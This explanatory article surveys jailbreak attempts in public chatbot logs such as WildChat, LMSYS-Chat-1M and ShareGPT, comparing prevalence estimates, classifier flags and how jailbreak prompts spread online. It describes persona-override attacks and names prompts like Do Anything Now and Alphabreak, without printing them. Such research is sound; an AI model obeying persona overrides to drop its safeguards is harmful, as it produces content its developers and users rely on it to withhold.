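# Jailbreak attempts in public chatbot logs used as fine-tuning data

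## What are the public chat logs, and what is a jailbreak attempt?

Public chat logs are collections of real conversations between people and AI chatbots. The three main ones are ShareGPT, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which researchers began to gather in 2023. Social scientists and computer scientists use them to study what people ask of chatbots, and developers use them as training data for new language models. Some people in the logs were trying to get a chatbot to produce things its developer had trained it to refuse. Those conversations are in the same files as homework questions and requests for code, so a model trained on the files may be trained on those attempts too.

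A chatbot such as ChatGPT lets people type messages to a language model, which is a program that predicts how a text continues. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to build a chatbot. The model first learns from a very large body of text. Developers then train it further on example conversations so that it answers requests, a stage called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. This stage makes each example reply more likely after a similar request, whether or not the reply was good. Many developers then also train the model on people's preferences between answers. Companies mostly keep their example conversations private, which is a large part of why outside researchers wanted their own logs.

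A jailbreak attempt is a user's effort to make a chatbot produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The user's aim defines the attempt, so it counts even if the chatbot refuses. A reply that declines the request is a refusal, and one that does what the user asked is a compliant reply.

Many attempts take the form of a persona override, in which the user tells the chatbot to become a named character free of its rules. Zhao and colleagues print one example in full. It begins with an announcement that an unrestricted character has replaced the chatbot for the rest of the conversation, followed by a long description of how the character behaves and a space for the user's own request, in this case for a sexual story. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the jailbreak prompts in their log were exact copies of texts circulating online, so a researcher can find them by searching for known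 wording. The team withheld the other prompts it had identified, offering them only to people who could justify the request as safety research.

### How the three main logs came about

ShareGPT started as a convenient way to share ChatGPT conversations, and nobody seems to have planned a dataset. The developers Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston released it in December 2022, a couple of weeks after ChatGPT's launch, as a browser extension that turned a conversation into a web link. Until then, people had been posting screenshots. The Voicebot news item *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links* reported more than 4,500 uses in the first few days. The Chrome Web Store's *ShareGPT* listing offers permanent links to share with friends.

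The site also had a public interface that let programs fetch the shared pages. The Vicuna Team (2023), a group of students and academics from several universities, used it to gather about 70,000 conversations for training an open chatbot. They filtered out some inappropriate or low-quality samples and had no plan to release the rest. Other people did release copies. *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K* describes one that grew from 52,000 to about 90,000 conversations before the interface closed, and Zhao and colleagues worked with 94,145. "ShareGPT" therefore refers to several files that differ in size and cleaning, and a finding about one may not hold for another. It is also unclear whether people who clicked the share button to publish a conversation were agreeing to its use in training.

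*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is a log of conversations from a website that gave free access to 25 language models from April to August 2023, with no registration. Visitors could talk to one model, compare two chosen models side by side, or put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The log includes all three kinds of conversation. Visitors had to accept terms of use that allowed the site's team to release what they typed.

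Most replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from fairly weak open models. Vicuna-13B, the chatbot trained on ShareGPT, was the default choice and accounts for 490,712 of the million conversations, compared with 7,304 for GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the prompts are the valuable part, since other models can write new answers to them.

Before release, Zheng and colleagues tried to remove conversations that contained personal information. They deliberately kept unsafe conversations so that researchers could study them, and they labeled every message with the output of OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic classifier. They also left in duplicates and low-quality material. Scripts appear to have submitted some clusters of near-identical prompts in batches. Early in the site's history, in March 2023, the Vicuna demo opened with the Moderation API screening out inappropriate inputs. Yet the log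 contains thousands of user messages that the same API flags, so any screening that remained let many through.

WildChat is the most deliberately collected of the three logs. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) offered people free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in exchange for their chat history. Zhao and colleagues ran two chatbots, one using GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Neither required an account. The release covers 9 April 2023 to the end of April 2024. About 76% of the conversations are with GPT-3.5 Turbo, partly because the team suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 for lack of money.

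The servers recorded each turn separately. A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply, though some studies count these as two turns. Zhao and colleagues joined the turns into 1,054,528 conversations by matching the earlier text, the IP address and the technical details that a browser sends. They set 14,743 conversations aside for a benchmark and released the other 1,039,785, although one passage of their paper gives the total as 1,009,245.

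WildChat users consented twice. An opening screen listed what the service would collect and gave research, service improvement and product development as the uses. A second window then asked users to confirm "that my data may be published or shared". These terms were clearer than ShareGPT's. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of the personal details people disclose to chatbots, distinguishes ShareGPT users, who chose to share particular chats, from WildChat users, who gave their data in exchange for access. But Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, wonder how many people read the WildChat agreement or understood what it implied.

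Zhao and colleagues used automatic tools to strip names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details in ten languages. They replaced each internet address with a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same address. For location, they kept only the country and state. Gupta and colleagues report that researchers later found sensitive data still in the files and alerted WildChat's makers, who removed more of it.

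WildChat exists in a full version and an ordinary one, which leaves out conversations that an automatic classifier flagged as harmful. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) puts the ordinary version at 837,989 conversations. Two developers who both report training on "WildChat" may therefore have used rather different data.

The table compares the three logs. The figures for ShareGPT and WildChat come from Zhao and colleagues, and those for LMSYS-Chat-1M come from Zheng and colleagues.

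| | ShareGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 94,145 (other copies differ) | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Users | No count | 210,479 internet addresses | 204,736 internet addresses |
| Average turns | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Languages | 41 | 154 | 68 |
| Models | ChatGPT | 25, mostly open | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 |
| Consent | User published a link | Terms of use | Agreement and second confirmation |
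| Removed before release | Depends on the copy | Conversations with personal information | Personal details; also flagged conversations in the ordinary version |

Two of the rows need some care. The number of internet addresses only roughly indicates the number of people, since a household can share one address and a traveller can use several. The language counts use different methods. Zheng and colleagues counted every language their detection software reported, while Zhao and colleagues counted only languages that appeared in more than 100 user prompts, and give a figure of 65 for LMSYS-Chat-1M. The share of turns in English is probably the better guide. It is 92% in ShareGPT, 78% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 53% in WildChat, where Chinese and Russian are the next most common languages.

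### Later collections

Ai2 kept its free service running, and an extended release, WildChat-4.8M, includes conversations up to the end of July 2025. The chatbots in it range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to the much later GPT-4.1-mini, according to *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026). The open version contains 3.20 million conversations and excludes 1.54 million that were flagged.

Those totals overstate how much new conversation there is. The user-simulator study that measured the two downloads found about 331,000 duplicates in the open version, plus 759,000 conversations that were already in the first WildChat. Potts and Sudhof estimate that more than 200,000 transcripts come from a single automated agent, which someone had apparently connected to a group chat for players of an online game. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, limited their main analysis to conversations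 before September 2024 because they found so many templated prompts in the later months, for jobs such as bulk translation. They also warn that hashed addresses don't reliably identify one user over time.

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeats ShareGPT's method on a larger scale. By then, the chatbot companies offered their own share buttons. The team searched the Internet Archive, a public archive of web pages, for addresses that matched the pattern of a shared chat, then opened and copied each page. The dataset contains 142,808 conversations in 95 languages from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dated April 2023 to October 2025. Of these, 102,740 are from ChatGPT and only 946 are from Claude. The team removed personal details with the same software used for WildChat, and they limit the data to non-commercial research.

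Users made the public links to their chats voluntarily, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* presents such links as a way to show a chat to friends, colleagues and collaborators. After a researcher found more than 130,000 shared chats readable on the Internet Archive, 404 Media noted in *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* that users may not have realised that anyone could view them. Biswas and Lin (2026) analyse ShareChat and the extended WildChat together in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, but caution that the two datasets differ in how the conversations were gathered, which models took part and what the files preserve.

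The newest collection, *sharetrawl*, extends ShareChat and grows every week. On 9 September 2026 it held 244,484 shared conversations from nine platforms, about 31% of them from links on ShareChat's list. Its maintainers find the others through web archives, code repositories, forums and social media. They say they do this because public logs lag months behind live use and releases often leave out the harmful output that safety researchers want to see. An automatic screen keeps child-safety material out. People who find themselves in the data can ask for removal, and the maintainers then erase the conversation from earlier revisions as well. The maintainers approve access requests by hand, and anyone who trains a model on the data must first agree to apply their own filtering.

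### What a flag measures

A million conversations are too many for people to read, so the makers of these logs used automatic classifiers. A conversation or message is flagged when a classifier marks it as harmful. Two classifiers appear throughout the research.

OpenAI's Moderation API takes a message and returns a score for each of several kinds of harm, plus a flag for whether the message is harmful by OpenAI's standards. The version that Zheng and colleagues used covered hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Detoxify, a free program from 2020, scores a text on seven dimensions, including insults, threats, obscenity and sexually explicit language, and the researcher picks the cut-off. WildChat and ShareChat both count a message as toxic above 0.1, a low cut-off, while *sharetrawl* uses 0.5, so "flagged by Detoxify" means different things in different logs. Detoxify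 also supports only some languages, and Yan and colleagues had to drop turns in the others.

Of the user turns in WildChat that at least one of the two classifiers flagged, both flagged only a little over a third. Zhao and colleagues checked by hand some of the turns that only one classifier had flagged and judged most of them to be toxic. This suggests that the classifiers disagree more because each misses many toxic turns than because either raises many false alarms.

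Zheng and colleagues collected 110 toxic messages that one version of the Moderation API had failed to flag, added 25 harmless ones, and tested the API's next version on the set. It scored 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while GPT-4 with written instructions scored 0.71. The messages were chosen to be hard, so we can't infer much from its score about ordinary messages, but the test does show that an unflagged message can be harmful.

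Even a perfect classifier of harmful text could not reliably identify jailbreak attempts, because it may well also flag a plain request for an explicit story that uses no trick to get round a refusal. A jailbreak attempt also requires a chatbot that refuses some requests, and Zheng and colleagues describe Vicuna and Alpaca, two of the most used models in their log, as lacking safety-related training. Much of the flagged material in LMSYS-Chat-1M may therefore come from people who asked such a model for something and got it.

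The Moderation API also misses some jailbreak attempts. In one that it failed to flag, the user told the chatbot to override its content settings and then asked for a sentence built around a racial slur. Requests for help with fraud or computer crime fall outside the five categories unless the wording is violent or abusive. WildChat's ordinary download may therefore still contain jailbreak attempts, even though flagged conversations have been removed. A whole conversation is removed if either classifier flags any turn, but an attempt in mild language that drew a polite refusal could easily go unflagged.

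Researchers have handled this gap in different ways, so their counts differ. Zheng and colleagues call a conversation an "attempt" if it contains any flagged user message, which includes plain requests. Zhao and colleagues search for seven well-known jailbreak prompts, which finds real attempts but misses prompts that users wrote themselves. *sharetrawl* uses one language model to screen each conversation and a stronger one to score and label those that pass. "Jailbreak" is one of its sixteen labels, alongside misinformation, defamation and privacy. No human has checked the labels.

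## How common are jailbreak attempts in the logs?

Studies that look directly for jailbreak attempts in public chat logs find rates of about 0.3% to 1.75%, too low to support the common description of the logs as full of them. Higher figures, up to 22.8% for one model, mostly count sexual or otherwise harmful messages, many of which involve no attempt to get around a refusal. Every direct measure misses some attempts, so the true share may well be higher, but it would have to be several times higher to count as large.

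### Known prompts and flagged turns in WildChat

Zhao and colleagues picked out the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts in WildChat and counted how often each occurs. The total is 9,845, but they don't define an occurrence. If each is a separate conversation, the seven prompts appear in 9,845 of 1,039,785 conversations, or 0.95%. If each is a separate turn, they make up 9,845 of 2,639,415 turns, or 0.37%.

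The unit matters because one conversation can contain the same prompt several times. A user might paste it again after a refusal, for example. WildChat's servers also recorded the whole earlier conversation with every new request, so a search of the raw requests would find a single pasted prompt again at each later turn. At most 0.95% of conversations, therefore, contain any of these seven prompts.

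The total for all jailbreak attempts could be higher. The counts fall from 3,903 for the most common prompt to 274 for the seventh, so each prompt further down the list would add little, but there may be very many of them. Some users also rewrote the well-known prompts or wrote their own.

The rates based on flags are very different. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user turns and the Moderation API flagged 6.05%. At least one of the two flagged 10.46%, and both flagged 3.73%, so the rate changes by a factor of nearly three depending on which of these counts is used.

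The 10.46% comes to about 276,000 user turns. Even if every occurrence of a known jailbreak prompt were a separate flagged turn, the seven prompts would account for less than 4% of them. The gap is very large, though the comparison somewhat understates the role of jailbreaks, because a persona override in the first message can shape a whole conversation without being repeated in later flagged turns.

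Most of the flagged material is sexual. The Moderation API put 88.51% of the user turns it flagged in that category.

Counting by conversation raises the rate again, because a single flagged turn marks the whole conversation. Based on the size that *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* gives for the ordinary version, about 19% of conversations in the full log contain at least one flagged turn. A writer could therefore correctly calculate a rate of 0.4%, 4%, 10% or 19% from the same log.

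### What counts as an attempt in LMSYS-Chat-1M

The highest figure comes from a table in which Zheng and colleagues use "attempts" in their broad sense to mean conversations with any flagged user message. They give counts for seven of the 25 models, and the percentages below are calculated from those counts.

| Model | Conversations | "Attempts" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 3.2% |
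| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 | 4.9% |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 22.8% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7,578 | 175 | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 5.0% |
| Claude-2 | 2,241 | 78 | 3.5% |
| All seven | 631,386 | 27,503 | 4.4% |

Vicuna-33B is an outlier, with 5% of these conversations but 26% of the attempts. Without it, the overall share drops to 3.4%. Zheng and colleagues do not explain why its users were seven times as likely as those of the smaller Vicuna to send a flagged message. I would normally guess that the cause was a script or a handful of very persistent people, but the published counts are not enough to tell.

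Zheng and colleagues warn that the table contains duplicate and near-duplicate prompts. Visitors could also send one prompt to two models side by side, so a single attempt may count under both. Sexual content accounts for 93% of the Vicuna-33B conversations with a flagged reply, compared with 81% for Vicuna-13B, which would be consistent with a few users repeatedly seeking sexual content.

Zheng and colleagues sorted the prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 groups by topic. Three groups covered unsafe topics. Two other groups contained many near-identical texts built on one template, probably from scripts. Those scripts therefore added ordinary conversations to the total, which lowers the share of jailbreak attempts.

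The paper's other main figure is 54,427 flagged conversations, or 5.4% of the million. A conversation counts as flagged if the API flagged any message in it, including one written by the model. The API marked 33,968 of these conversations as sexual and 21,167 as harassment, and a conversation could be in both categories.

Zhao and colleagues also ran the API on 1,000 random examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and it flagged 3.08% of user turns. If the examples were conversations of average length, that is about 60 flagged turns. The rate is probably lower than WildChat's 6.05%, but the sample is too small to measure the difference precisely.

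In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) define jailbreaking as any conversation that results in harmful output, whatever the user intended. In practice, they sorted conversations by toxicity score. They called a conversation an unsuccessful jailbreak if only the user's side passed the cut-off, and a successful one if both sides did. The two groups together make up 5.0% of their 2.2 million conversations, but this is again a rate of toxic language.

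### What people found when they read the messages

The best evidence on jailbreaking itself comes from *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study in which people read the messages. The study used a random sample of what visitors typed into the Vicuna demo between 30 March and 12 April 2023. It included only the first message of each conversation and excluded uninformative messages and the few that were not in English.

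Four of the researchers labelled a trial batch of 720 messages as toxic or not. They agreed 96% of the time and judged 7.22% to be toxic. They noticed that some messages tried to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content by wrapping the request in harmless-looking text, and gave these an extra label, "jailbreaking". This is close to the ordinary meaning, but the focus on toxic content may leave out attempts to get, for example, instructions for fraud.

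To save work, the team treated messages as harmless if an automatic classifier, Perspective API, gave them very low toxicity scores. In the trial, this rule would have missed one toxic message out of 48. Two people read each of the remaining messages, the team discussed every disagreement, and GPT-4 rechecked the messages they had marked as harmless.

Lin and colleagues labelled 1.75% of the 10,166 messages in the finished dataset, or about 178, as jailbreaking. They labelled 7.10% as toxic.

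The 1.75% is probably a slight undercount for the demo. In the first round of labelling, the team used Perspective API to set aside 4,668 messages. At its recommended setting, Perspective API detected only 1.2% of jailbreak prompts, but the team used a far more cautious cut-off, so it is unlikely to have missed many. The study also doesn't cover attempts that began later in a conversation, and two weeks of visitors to a new demo may not resemble the visitors of the following months.

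Lin and colleagues then tested existing classifiers on half of the data. The Moderation API flagged 10.5% of the jailbreak prompts, or about nine of roughly 90. Of all the messages it flagged, 84.3% were toxic, but it missed most of the toxic messages. A classifier that the team trained on six older toxicity datasets combined caught 37.2% of toxic messages and only 5.1% of jailbreak prompts.

A flag count therefore misses most jailbreak attempts of this kind and also includes plain requests, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

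Merging the two human labels also causes problems. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on judging chatbot safety against written policies, audits ToxicChat and finds that many of the disagreements between its own verdicts and the dataset's arise because toxicity and jailbreaking are separate labels, which do not reduce to a single verdict of safe or unsafe. For example, when a chatbot refuses a jailbreak attempt, the prompt is hostile but the reply is harmless. Some records contained no reply.

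### Two stricter counts

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, needed harmless prompts from 2023 to build a test for jailbreak detectors, so they had to remove any jailbreak attempts from the part of WildChat they used. They had another model, Mistral, answer each prompt and ran the answers through the Moderation API. They then read the roughly 1,200 prompts whose answers the API had flagged.

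Only 54 of the 19,704 prompts in the sample (0.27%) were jailbreak attempts. The team kept the other 19,650 as benign.

That rate is almost certainly too low for WildChat as a whole. Piet and colleagues looked for general-purpose prompts, which a user can combine with any harmful request, and left out tricks written for one purpose. No human reviewed the attempts that failed against Mistral. They also describe WildChat as limited to benign chats in one place and as unfiltered in another, so they may have used the ordinary version, which leaves out flagged conversations.

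Only 54 of the 1,200 prompts that drew a flagged answer, or about one in 22, were reusable jailbreaks. This is probably the more useful number. Some of the rest will have been single-purpose tricks, but it is direct evidence that harmful output and jailbreaking should be counted separately.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes an automatic filter that is more selective than a flag alone but less thorough than a human reading. The researchers collected single-turn conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat in which the Moderation API had flagged the prompt or the reply. They gave the prompts to Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training, and kept those whose new replies Llama Guard, another classifier, labeled harmful. They reasoned that the model would refuse a plain harmful request, so a prompt that drew a harmful reply probably contained some trick.

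This left 7,873 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 8,981 from WildChat, or about 0.8% and 0.9% of all conversations in the respective logs. The filter depends heavily on what Tulu2-7B refuses. It keeps plain requests that the model would answer and drops real jailbreak attempts that failed. Conversations with several turns, about 41% of WildChat, were never candidates.

### Conversations that people chose to share

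ShareGPT has the lowest rate of flagged material of the three main logs. Zhao and colleagues found that the Moderation API flagged 0.16% of user turns in ShareGPT, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. Sexual content explains most of the difference, with rates of 0.08% in ShareGPT and 5.93% in WildChat.

Reluctance to publish erotica probably doesn't fully explain ShareGPT's lower rate. ShareChat also consists of conversations that people chose to share, yet Yan and colleagues report that the API flagged 2.9% of its user turns. The rate was 2.8% for the ChatGPT conversations alone, so the presence of other chatbots doesn't account for the difference between the two datasets. Cleaning of the ShareGPT copy, changes in how people use ChatGPT and changes to the API may all have contributed.

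The 0.16% also does not show that jailbreak attempts are rare in ShareGPT. Zhao and colleagues counted known jailbreak prompts in WildChat but not in ShareGPT. If the API misses jailbreak prompts in ShareGPT as often as it did in ToxicChat, ShareGPT could contain more jailbreak attempts than flagged turns.

The most recent labels come from *sharetrawl*, whose maintainers had AI models judge 243,997 shared conversations in September 2026. GLM-5.3-flash screened the conversations and passed some on to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored each from 0 to 100. The maintainers flag conversations that score 50 or above, which came to 14,998, or 6.15% of the total.

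The label "jailbreak" applies to 1,173 conversations, or 0.48% of the total, far fewer than the 12,564 labeled as misinformation. A conversation can have several labels, so a jailbreak attempt that produced sexual content could be counted in both categories.

The maintainers checked whether the screening model was discarding harmful conversations by having Claude Opus 4.8 score 2,000 of the rejected ones, and it flagged only one. This is reassuring about harm in general, but it doesn't test the jailbreak label. The dataset's documentation doesn't define that label or explain how the judge treats an attempt that the chatbot refused. If a refusal lowers the harm score below 50, failed attempts could be largely missing. The label also can't cover attempts that people didn't share, and the maintainers caution that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous".

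The flagged share depends heavily on the classifier. In the same files, Detoxify flags 1.69% of messages at the maintainers' cut-off, while Llama Guard flags 4.80%. The rate for whole conversations also varies by chatbot, from 2.28% for Perplexity to 10.37% for Grok, so a change in the mix of platforms would change the overall rate even if users behaved the same way.

### The extended WildChat

Harmful material appears to make up a much larger share of the extended WildChat than of the first release. Potts and Sudhof's totals imply that the classifiers flagged about 32% of the extended log, up from about 19%.

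This does not show a change in what people typically ask for, because a very small number of sources supply much of the data. Hicke and Tomlinson set aside 3,099 hashed addresses that had more than 161 conversations each or were linked to more than three countries, states or languages. These were 0.2% of the addresses in the open version but accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. A few such sources among the flagged conversations could raise the rate a great deal.

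*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) gives an example from the open version. While filtering out toxic text, the researchers dropped every conversation that mentioned any of four characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*, to remove one prolific user's output. Bulk jobs such as translation, by contrast, lower the rate by adding many harmless conversations.

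The same authors removed many conversations "attempting to circumvent the restrictions of the WildChat API". In these, users pasted earlier dialogue or worked examples into the first message to get round the limits of the free service. They weren't necessarily trying to overcome a refusal, as they would be in a jailbreak attempt.

Cleaning can also remove real attempts. The authors dropped a conversation if its first seven words opened at least 50 conversations and its first twelve opened at least 15. That is a sensible way to remove scripts, but it would also remove a persona override that hundreds of people had copied from the same web page. A jailbreak rate measured after such cleaning would understate the rate in the raw log.

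These studies aimed to describe user habits or build simulated users, and they do not report a jailbreak rate for the extended log. The 32% figure is only the share of conversations that were flagged.

None of the logs is a representative sample of chatbot users, so even an exact count of jailbreak attempts in them would not give the rate among the general public. Zhao and colleagues suspect that WildChat's anonymity attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a service with accounts, and note that links to WildChat circulated on several Reddit forums. Zheng and colleagues describe their visitors as mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat use looks most like that of the heaviest users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

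### The measures side by side

The first five rows of the table concern jailbreaking, although the filter based on Tulu2-7B is a less clean measure of it than the others. The remaining rows, including the one Zheng and colleagues call "attempts", measure harmful or sexual content. The units differ too much for an average to be meaningful. Absolute numbers also matter for training, since 1% of WildChat is more than 10,000 conversations.

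| Log and measure | Unit | Judge | Rate | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat sample, general-purpose jailbreak prompts | Prompt | Moderation API on new replies, then human readers | 0.27% | Jailbreaking |
| WildChat, seven known jailbreak prompts | Turn or conversation | Count of known prompts | 0.37% or 0.95% | Jailbreaking |
| *sharetrawl*, "jailbreak" label | Conversation | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.48% | Jailbreaking |
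| LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, flagged prompts that drew a harmful reply from Tulu2-7B | Single-turn conversation, as a share of all | Moderation API and Llama Guard | 0.8% and 0.9% | Jailbreaking, with some plain requests |
| ToxicChat, "jailbreaking" label | First message | Human readers | 1.75% | Jailbreaking |
| ShareGPT, flagged | User turn | Moderation API | 0.16% | Harmful content |
| ShareChat, flagged | User turn | Moderation API | 2.9% | Harmful content |
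| WildChat, flagged by both classifiers | User turn | Detoxify and Moderation API | 3.73% | Harmful content, mostly sexual |
| WildChat, flagged by either classifier | User turn | Detoxify or Moderation API | 10.46% | Harmful content, mostly sexual |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, "attempts" | Conversation with a flagged user message | Moderation API | 2.3% to 22.8%, by model | Harmful content |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, flagged | Conversation with any flagged message | Moderation API | 5.4% | Harmful content, mostly sexual |
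| *sharetrawl*, any harm | Conversation | Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.15% | Harmful content, mostly misinformation |
| ToxicChat, "toxic" label | First message | Human readers | 7.10% | Harmful content |
| WildChat, left out of the ordinary version | Conversation | Detoxify or Moderation API | About 19% | Harmful content |
| Extended WildChat, left out of the open version | Conversation | Automatic classifiers | About 32% | Harmful content |

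## Who made the attempts, and what did they want?

The known jailbreak attempts in WildChat came from well under 1% of its IP addresses. Most were attempts to get sexual text, and many used prompts that other people had written and posted online. The logs rarely show why users made these attempts, so the evidence on motives comes mainly from interviews and surveys, whose participants may differ from the people in the logs.

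### A small number of heavy users

Zhao and colleagues counted how many addresses used each of the seven well-known jailbreak prompts and how many times each prompt occurs. The last column of the table shows one count divided by the other.

| Prompt | Occurrences | Addresses | Occurrences per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 |
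| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 |

The most common prompt, an erotic persona override, makes up 40% of the occurrences but comes from only 211 addresses, or about 18 occurrences per address. That is high whether an occurrence means a conversation or a turn, since the average address in WildChat accounts for about 5 conversations, or 13 turns. Do Anything Now, a general-purpose persona override, came from more than twice as many addresses but was used far less often at each.

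At most 1,297 addresses, or 0.6% of the log's 204,736, used the prompts in the table. This is the sum of the address column, which counts an address three times if it used three of the prompts. The minimum is 531, the number of addresses that used Do Anything Now. Neither number includes people who wrote their own prompts or used less common ones.

The averages may also hide wide variation. The average would be the same if 200 of the 211 addresses had used the erotic persona once each and the other eleven had used it more than 330 times each.

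Addresses also don't correspond exactly to people. Zhao and colleagues noticed that some users' addresses changed mid-conversation, probably because their internet connection had changed, and had to relax their matching rules to keep those conversations whole. One persistent user could therefore count as several addresses, which would make the real concentration even greater than the table shows. Shared addresses cause the opposite error, and people looking for erotica may be more likely than most to use a VPN, which can put many users behind one address.

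Browser details rarely change on a given device, so they could improve the estimate of how many people made the attempts. Zhao and colleagues point out that researchers could combine these details with the hashed addresses to link one user's conversations, but they chose not to provide such links themselves. Linking conversations this way would also mean closer tracking of users who were promised anonymity.

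### Mostly sexual text

The three prompts with openly erotic names account for 6,470 of the 9,845 occurrences, or about two thirds. Flagged material in general is also mostly sexual. The sexual category covers 88.51% of flagged user turns, but another breakdown in the same paper implies a share closer to 98%, so the exact figure is uncertain.

The count of named prompts is better evidence about jailbreak attempts than flags are, because flags include many plain requests and tend to miss subjects such as fraud. However, a general-purpose prompt such as Do Anything Now could precede any kind of request.

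A user who clearly asked for a sexual story may have wanted to read it, sell it, or test whether the filter would block it. Repeated use of the same erotic prompt best fits wanting to read the story, since someone who only wanted to test the filter would have little reason to come back many times.

### How the prompts spread

Many of the attempts in WildChat are exact copies of texts from social media, so the person who pasted a prompt was often not its author. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, studied where people published such prompts. They collected 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, using Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They identified 1,405 as jailbreak prompts, mainly from the tags users gave them. Three people checked a sample of 400 and agreed almost perfectly.

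The 1,405 jailbreaks make up 9.3% of the collection, but this percentage doesn't show how often people try to jailbreak chatbots. Several of the sources existed specifically to share jailbreaks, and the team took only posts tagged as jailbreaks from the largest Reddit forum.

Most of the people who wrote these prompts were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak prompt, 632 did so only once. Only 28 accounts kept sharing prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most productive was a Discord account that posted 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models.

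Shen and colleagues also grouped the prompts into 131 families of similar wording. About nine in ten families were small and short-lived. On average, two accounts shared them over 42 days. The eleven largest lasted 208 days on average and involved 24 accounts each. The team suggests that people passed on and adapted the prompts that worked, while the others soon disappeared. People commenting on the posts often discussed whether a prompt still worked, which fits this explanation.

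A family of jailbreak prompts typically began on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. Do Anything Now first appeared in the team's data in a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants appeared in other forums and on Discord about a month later. From September 2023 onward, more than three quarters of new jailbreak prompts came from the websites.

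Some prompt writers tried to prevent this spread. The prompt family that includes Alphabreak, one of the seven prompts in WildChat, took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and Shen and colleagues found posts asking members not to share it publicly in case the companies noticed. Alphabreak still appears in chats from at least 72 WildChat addresses. The users may have been members of the original group or people who found the prompt after it leaked.

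A few people wrote the popular jailbreak prompts, and a larger group, still a tiny share of WildChat's users, pasted them in, sometimes repeatedly. A log can therefore contain many attempts even if few users write their own prompts.

### Did attackers reach a ceiling?

Creo and colleagues argue that ordinary users who attempt jailbreaks are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity, perhaps because of the limits of human thought and language. They conclude that attackers and defenders are therefore not in an endless arms race.

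The study's data consist of 2,224,629 conversations. Most come from LMSYS-Chat-1M (1,000,000) and WildChat (990,372), and the rest from ShareGPT, volunteer-written conversations, and two public events at the DEF CON hacking conference where people tried to make chatbots misbehave. With a toxicity cut-off of 0.5, the study's definition gives 36,288 successful jailbreaks (both sides toxic), 73,941 unsuccessful ones (only the user's side toxic) and 2,114,400 normal conversations.

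The team then sampled 103,981 conversations, taking up to 10,000 of each type from each source, and calculated twelve measures of complexity. These include message length, vocabulary variety, readability, compressibility, and how well a small language model predicts the text.

The team compared the groups using Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random message from one group scores higher than a random message from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither group tends to score higher. They treated anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible.

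The average across 36 comparisons was 0.016. Only three results were outside the negligible range, all from comparing successful jailbreaks with normal conversations. The successful jailbreaks were somewhat longer (0.20), had less varied vocabulary (−0.18) and scored slightly lower on the compression measure (−0.16).

User behaviour in WildChat also changed little over time. Between months in the first release, the toxicity of users' messages differed by an average of −0.04 and their complexity by −0.025. The chatbot's replies did become less toxic in June 2023, which the WildChat team attributes to a model update.

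These results are useful for understanding toxic conversations, but they cannot support a claim about a ceiling on attackers' ingenuity, because the definition puts plain requests for erotica in the same group as real jailbreak attempts. This dilutes any difference between real attempts and ordinary chats. If one in ten conversations in the "jailbreak" group were a real attempt, with real attempts far more complex than ordinary chats (a delta of 0.8) and the other nine no different from ordinary chats, the measured delta would be 0.08, which counts as negligible. One in ten may be too high for WildChat. When Piet and colleagues read the prompts that had drawn a flagged answer, only about one in 22 was a reusable jailbreak.

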